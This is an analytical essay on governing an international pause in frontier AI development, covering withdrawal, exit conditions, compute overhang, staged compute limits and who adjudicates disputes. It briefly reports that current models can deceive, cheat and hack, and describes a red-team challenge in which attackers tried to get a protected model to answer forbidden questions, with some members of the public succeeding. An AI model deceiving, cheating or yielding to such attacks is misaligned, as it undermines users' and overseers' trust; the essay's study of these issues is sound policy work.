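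In practice, the main penalty for either leading country if it cheated would be that the other resumed work. That could be a strong deterrent if the other were ready to restart at once, but if it had let its teams disperse, the cheat would keep its head start for longer. The two could act together against any other member, so enforcement would be strongest against the countries whose cheating mattered least.

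A member could also withdraw openly. The nuclear treaty requires three months' notice, but a country with a million H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days. A similar notice period would therefore be useful only if inspectors stayed until the period ended. Beijing would have particular reason to worry about withdrawal, because a new American president could abandon an agreement that the previous one signed.

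The draft is meant to make leaving less rewarding. The Council could cap annual production of AI chips so that no member builds up a stockpile. The rules on chip-making equipment are stricter than those on chips, because chips last only a few years while a factory could supply a country long after it left. These rules also limit what China could gain by signing, since it would get chips more easily than the equipment to make them.

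Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying the chips, but decided that monitoring was enough. If the chips were destroyed, a country that left would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI in the meantime. Members could instead keep part of their computing in one another's territory, so that a country that left would immediately lose access to that part. This would require the United States and China to depend on each other for a technology that both consider vital to their security.

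## Ending the pause and settling disputes

The test for ending a pause depends on what the pause is meant to give people time to do. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted alignment research and society to have time to catch up with AI, but it did not propose a test for whether either had caught up or say who would apply one.

### What the time is for

In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two for alignment research would help now in a way it would not have in 2023. Models then could barely deceive, cheat or hack, so he thinks studying those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do all three. He also thinks the public needs time to decide how to use the technology.

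A company could use the same reasoning to keep postponing a pause, because next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's. The best reply is that researchers can also use what they learn now to protect later models, which will be more dangerous to study.

Whether a year or two is enough depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works through an example based on the AI Futures Project's estimates. The most capable model in the example carries 57 times the monthly risk that the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If a laboratory puts all its compute into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months, which would fit Amodei's estimate. If each halving took six months, the total would be almost three years. Gan notes that nobody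 has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. The regulator in the example also allows a risk of nearly 5% a month, which few people would call safe.

Others would use the time to prepare for a longer stop. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wants American companies to secure themselves against foreign governments while researchers develop a science of risk assessment and diplomats seek an international ban. Governments could tell fairly easily when such a pause had succeeded, because the ban would either exist or not. A pause that lasts until researchers solve alignment has no such obvious end.

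### Why earlier agreements ended

In a July paper on how agreements to limit AI might end, Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mainly set out what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has met its goal.

Arms treaties have ended because they expired or a party wanted to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns, and let any party end it after about 14 years with two years' notice. It lapsed after Japan gave notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States left it in 2002. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired after ten years and a five-year extension. Russia had suspended its participation before then.

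These treaties had little need for a test of success. A ban on biological weapons can last forever without depriving people of much, because few want the weapons. A pause on AI withholds something many people want, so its members will keep asking when it ends.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no termination provision normally ends only when every party agrees. If the pause treaty had no exit rule, one government could keep the pause going after all the others thought it safe to resume.

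### Four ways to lift a pause

Finke separates conditions that relax an agreement, for example by raising a compute limit, from those that end it. He grades them on four criteria, ranked in this order: how accurately they reflect the danger, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Freedom for governments | Verifiability | Precedent |
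|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

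Ending the pause on a **fixed date** means nobody has to judge whether the work is done, but the pause could end before it is. If each halving in Gan's example took six months, a two-year pause would allow only four, and the risk would still be about 3.6 times the limit. Companies that expected the restrictions to lapse could also spend the last months preparing for a burst of development.

A **technical achievement** is closer to the purpose of a pause, provided that people can agree on what counts. Finke discusses several kinds of evidence:

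- Researchers extract the algorithm that a model has learned and prove that it meets a safety requirement. Many developers regard this as impossible in practice.
- Paid testers spend a fixed amount of time trying to make a model produce harmful output, and fail.
- Researchers identify all the concepts a model uses, well enough to explain its outputs.
- A council of experts estimates the chance of catastrophe over perhaps 25 years, with and without the agreement.

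The tested model would have to be above a set level of capability, since a weak model could pass by being unable to do much harm. Even then, a model could pass and still be unsafe. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. None got it to answer all ten, but several people did within five days after the developers opened the challenge to the public. Going 3,000 hours without a success shows with 95% confidence only that attackers succeed less than about once in 1,000 hours. If they spent 100,000 hours a year on it, they could still succeed about 100 times.

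Westover thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The pause might therefore never end under a strict standard, while under a vague one he expects auditors to approve dangerous models because the pressure to continue will be so strong. Broader conditions would still leave room for dispute over whether they had been met. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that development will not cause a catastrophe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cites a public statement that asks for broad scientific consensus and strong public support. Somebody would have to choose which scientists to ask and how many must agree, and that choice could determine whether there is a consensus.

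**Institutional readiness** could mean that every government submits a plan for coping with job losses and changes in international relations. Governments might submit their plans late or treat them as a formality. Finke notes that under the Paris Agreement on climate change, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. A period without AI incidents would be easier to check, but one database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A rule that required no incidents would probably never be met, and anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident.

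A **vote** lets governments weigh all this evidence, but it also gives companies a target for lobbying. If resuming were worth $1 billion a month to a company, it would profit from spending $100 million on lobbying that brought the restart forward by more than three days. A unanimity rule lets one government keep the pause in place, but under majority voting, a country that still thinks AI is too dangerous can be outvoted and end up back in a race.

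Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to finish a frontier data centre.

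This plan sensibly gives governments time to learn before they write the test. But a government eager to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire, so the pause would in practice end on a fixed date. The parties could reduce this risk by making the two-year extension automatic unless most of them voted against it.

### Compute overhang

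If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they build up a compute overhang, which lets them train much larger models as soon as the pause ends. Suppose the largest training run a company can afford grows fourfold a year. After a two-year pause, the company could train a model with 4 × 4 = 16 times as much compute as before, and researchers would have had no intermediate models from which to learn what to expect.

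Growth has recently been faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

| Yearly growth | Jump after a 1-year pause | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 6 times | 98 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
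| 5 times | 5 times | 25 times | 3,125 times |
| 6 times | 6 times | 36 times | 7,776 times |

The first row shows how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing. Training compute has grown faster, partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their maximum useful length of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a two-year pause would permit a 13-fold jump. The five-year figures are much less reliable, because companies might not keep buying chips they could not use for training.

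Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If researchers continued to make training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run with 16 times the compute would achieve as much as one with 144 times the compute would have at the start.

Gan finds that an overhang can also reduce risk. In the model, the danger comes partly from each new capability and partly from the time the world spends with dangerous models. A laboratory that resumes with more compute spends less time at each later stage. A 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid development therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that chance. But Gan assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger at any moment. People who worry about an overhang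 think it more than doubles the danger, because nobody has time to notice and correct mistakes when progress is sudden.

### Raising the limit in stages

Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the compute limit in steps. In the example below, the pause has lasted two years and the largest affordable training run keeps growing fourfold a year. The limit rises fourfold on the day the pause ends and fourfold again every six months after that. All figures are multiples of the largest run before the pause.

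| Months after the pause ends | Largest run with no limit | Largest run with a stepped limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 |

Both ways of ending the pause reach the same point after a year. But with the stepped limit, no training run is more than four times as large as the biggest before it, and researchers have six months to study each generation. If a model fails its tests, governments can hold the limit where it is.

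Algorithms improve between steps, so each step is larger than it looks. At the threefold rate, a fourfold step amounts to an almost sevenfold one. Holding the limit after a failed test would also let the overhang grow again, which would increase the pressure to release it.

Another option is to limit the share of compute that companies use to improve their models. Gan calculates that if compute grows fourfold a year, a laboratory that waits a year can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, or with one thirty-second if it waits two years. The rest could go to customers and safety research, and the jump would disappear as long as auditors could check the shares.

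Governments could also relax the rules by type of activity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would allow some specialised systems, such as those for biology and medicine, throughout a moratorium and permit more as researchers come to understand AI better. That would give people some of AI's benefits sooner, though officials would have to decide whether each system was as specialised as its developer said.

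### Who could settle disputes

The parties need someone to decide whether the conditions for each step have been met, and whether a suspicious data centre has broken the rules. These rulings must come faster the longer the pause lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leading country that has paused and a follower, six months behind, that secretly resumes. If the follower resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But compute keeps growing, so if it resumes after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. A ruling that took six months would therefore come in time at the start of the pause but too late two years in.

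In this example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. It would also last longer if both countries verified each other's safety research. These figures rest on assumed values, so they are a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last. They do suggest that the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposes for 2035 to 2040 would need cheap monitoring and quick rulings.

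The ratings below are rough, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements on an AI pause.

| Adjudicator | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical agency | Days to weeks | High | Good, if no single government or company controls its budget and staff | Fairly weak, because its officials answer to no voters |
| Council of governments | Weeks to years | Low without advisers | Poor, because members judge themselves and their rivals | Strong among its members |
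| National courts | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final ruling | Depends on expert witnesses | Good towards companies, doubtful towards their own country | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Each party can halt the others' computing | Minutes | None required | None, because the accuser decides | Weak unless a treaty limits the power |

Anthropic's October draft bill relied on national courts. These could settle a dispute between a government and a company on its territory, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to accept an American judge's ruling that it had violated the pause.

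A technical agency would be better than a council of governments at finding the facts, but a government might ignore its ruling or leave the agreement. North Korea cited a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of its reasons for withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A council would have more authority to act on a finding, but only if its voting rules allowed it to act against a powerful member.

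Finke also describes a system in which countries hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can stop another's work by withholding its key. He does not assume such a system will exist. It would remove the need to persuade a council, but it would also let a country withhold its key over an unrelated dispute.

### One disputed alarm

Suppose that, 14 months into a pause, a power meter at a data centre in Country A shows a rhythm typical of AI training. The site has 30,000 H100 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days. Country A says the chips are running a scientific simulation, which could produce a similar rhythm, but Country B doesn't believe it.

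| Day | A technical agency rules, and A can appeal to a council | B can halt the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency asks A for its computing records | B withholds its key, and the chips stop |
| 7 | A supplies some records and withholds others as military secrets | A halts one of B's data centres in return |
| 21 | Inspectors repeat some of the declared jobs and conclude that A has probably cheated | Inspectors reach the same conclusion, but the chips have been idle for three weeks |
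| 30 | The council meets, and A vetoes a ruling | The chips stay off until A explains the missing records |
| 100 | If A was training a model, it has finished | A has no new model |

The agency's finding would not stop the run, but it would give B public grounds for resuming its own work and help other governments decide whom to believe.

Halting the site would stop the run, but three idle weeks would cost about $30 million if the chips rented for $2 an hour each. That is little compared with letting a rival train a forbidden model, but most alarms would be false. The power-meter detector described earlier would raise about 180 false alarms a year across 500 data centres. Halting a site for three weeks after each one would cost $5.4 billion a year and give B an easy way to harass A.

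The two systems would work better together. B could halt a site at once, but the halt would lapse after 21 days unless the agency upheld it. If the alarm was false, B would pay for the lost computing. The agency would need access to military sites, because otherwise A could hide a violation by calling it secret.

### Whether company leaders should set the pace

None of the adjudicators in the table is an AI company, although companies know the most about their own models. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies should not decide how fast to develop AI. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects him to revise them if they hinder the company.

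Karpf applies this to the outside evaluators who work inside Anthropic. He argues that if they earn as much as its engineers, the money will come from people invested in the company, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to expose.

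Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because the November proposals that Lifland quotes would let the government block releases and training. But his point about incentives applies strongly to ending a pause. A company that loses money every month it waits should supply evidence about whether its models are safe, and someone else should judge that evidence. However, a government that thinks it is winning a race may be as keen to restart as any company.

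### Whether a temporary pause would become permanent

Some people fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that a pause would end, leaving only the gradual improvement of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, with flat spending, the compute in the largest affordable training run would take almost six years to grow tenfold, compared with 17 months at the recent rate of fivefold a year. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

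In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) argues that a very long stop is unlikely because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who worry about a long stop to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

Grace is more convincing that development would eventually resume, since the knowledge would survive and companies would still want the profits. wolajacy may be right that investors would take years to return, but the overhang would then be smaller, because companies would have stopped buying chips. A pause is therefore unlikely to cause both a long AI winter and an enormous jump in training at the end.

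Leicht has a different worry, that AI development would stop and then resume in a worse position, which he calls a blunder. For example, the United States might restart with a smaller lead and less cautious companies. An exit date would reassure investors and people who fear a permanent halt, but it would not prevent a restart from a worse position. If governments never agreed on conditions, the limits in Finke's plan would lapse after at most seven years, even if nobody had learned to control the models companies could then build.
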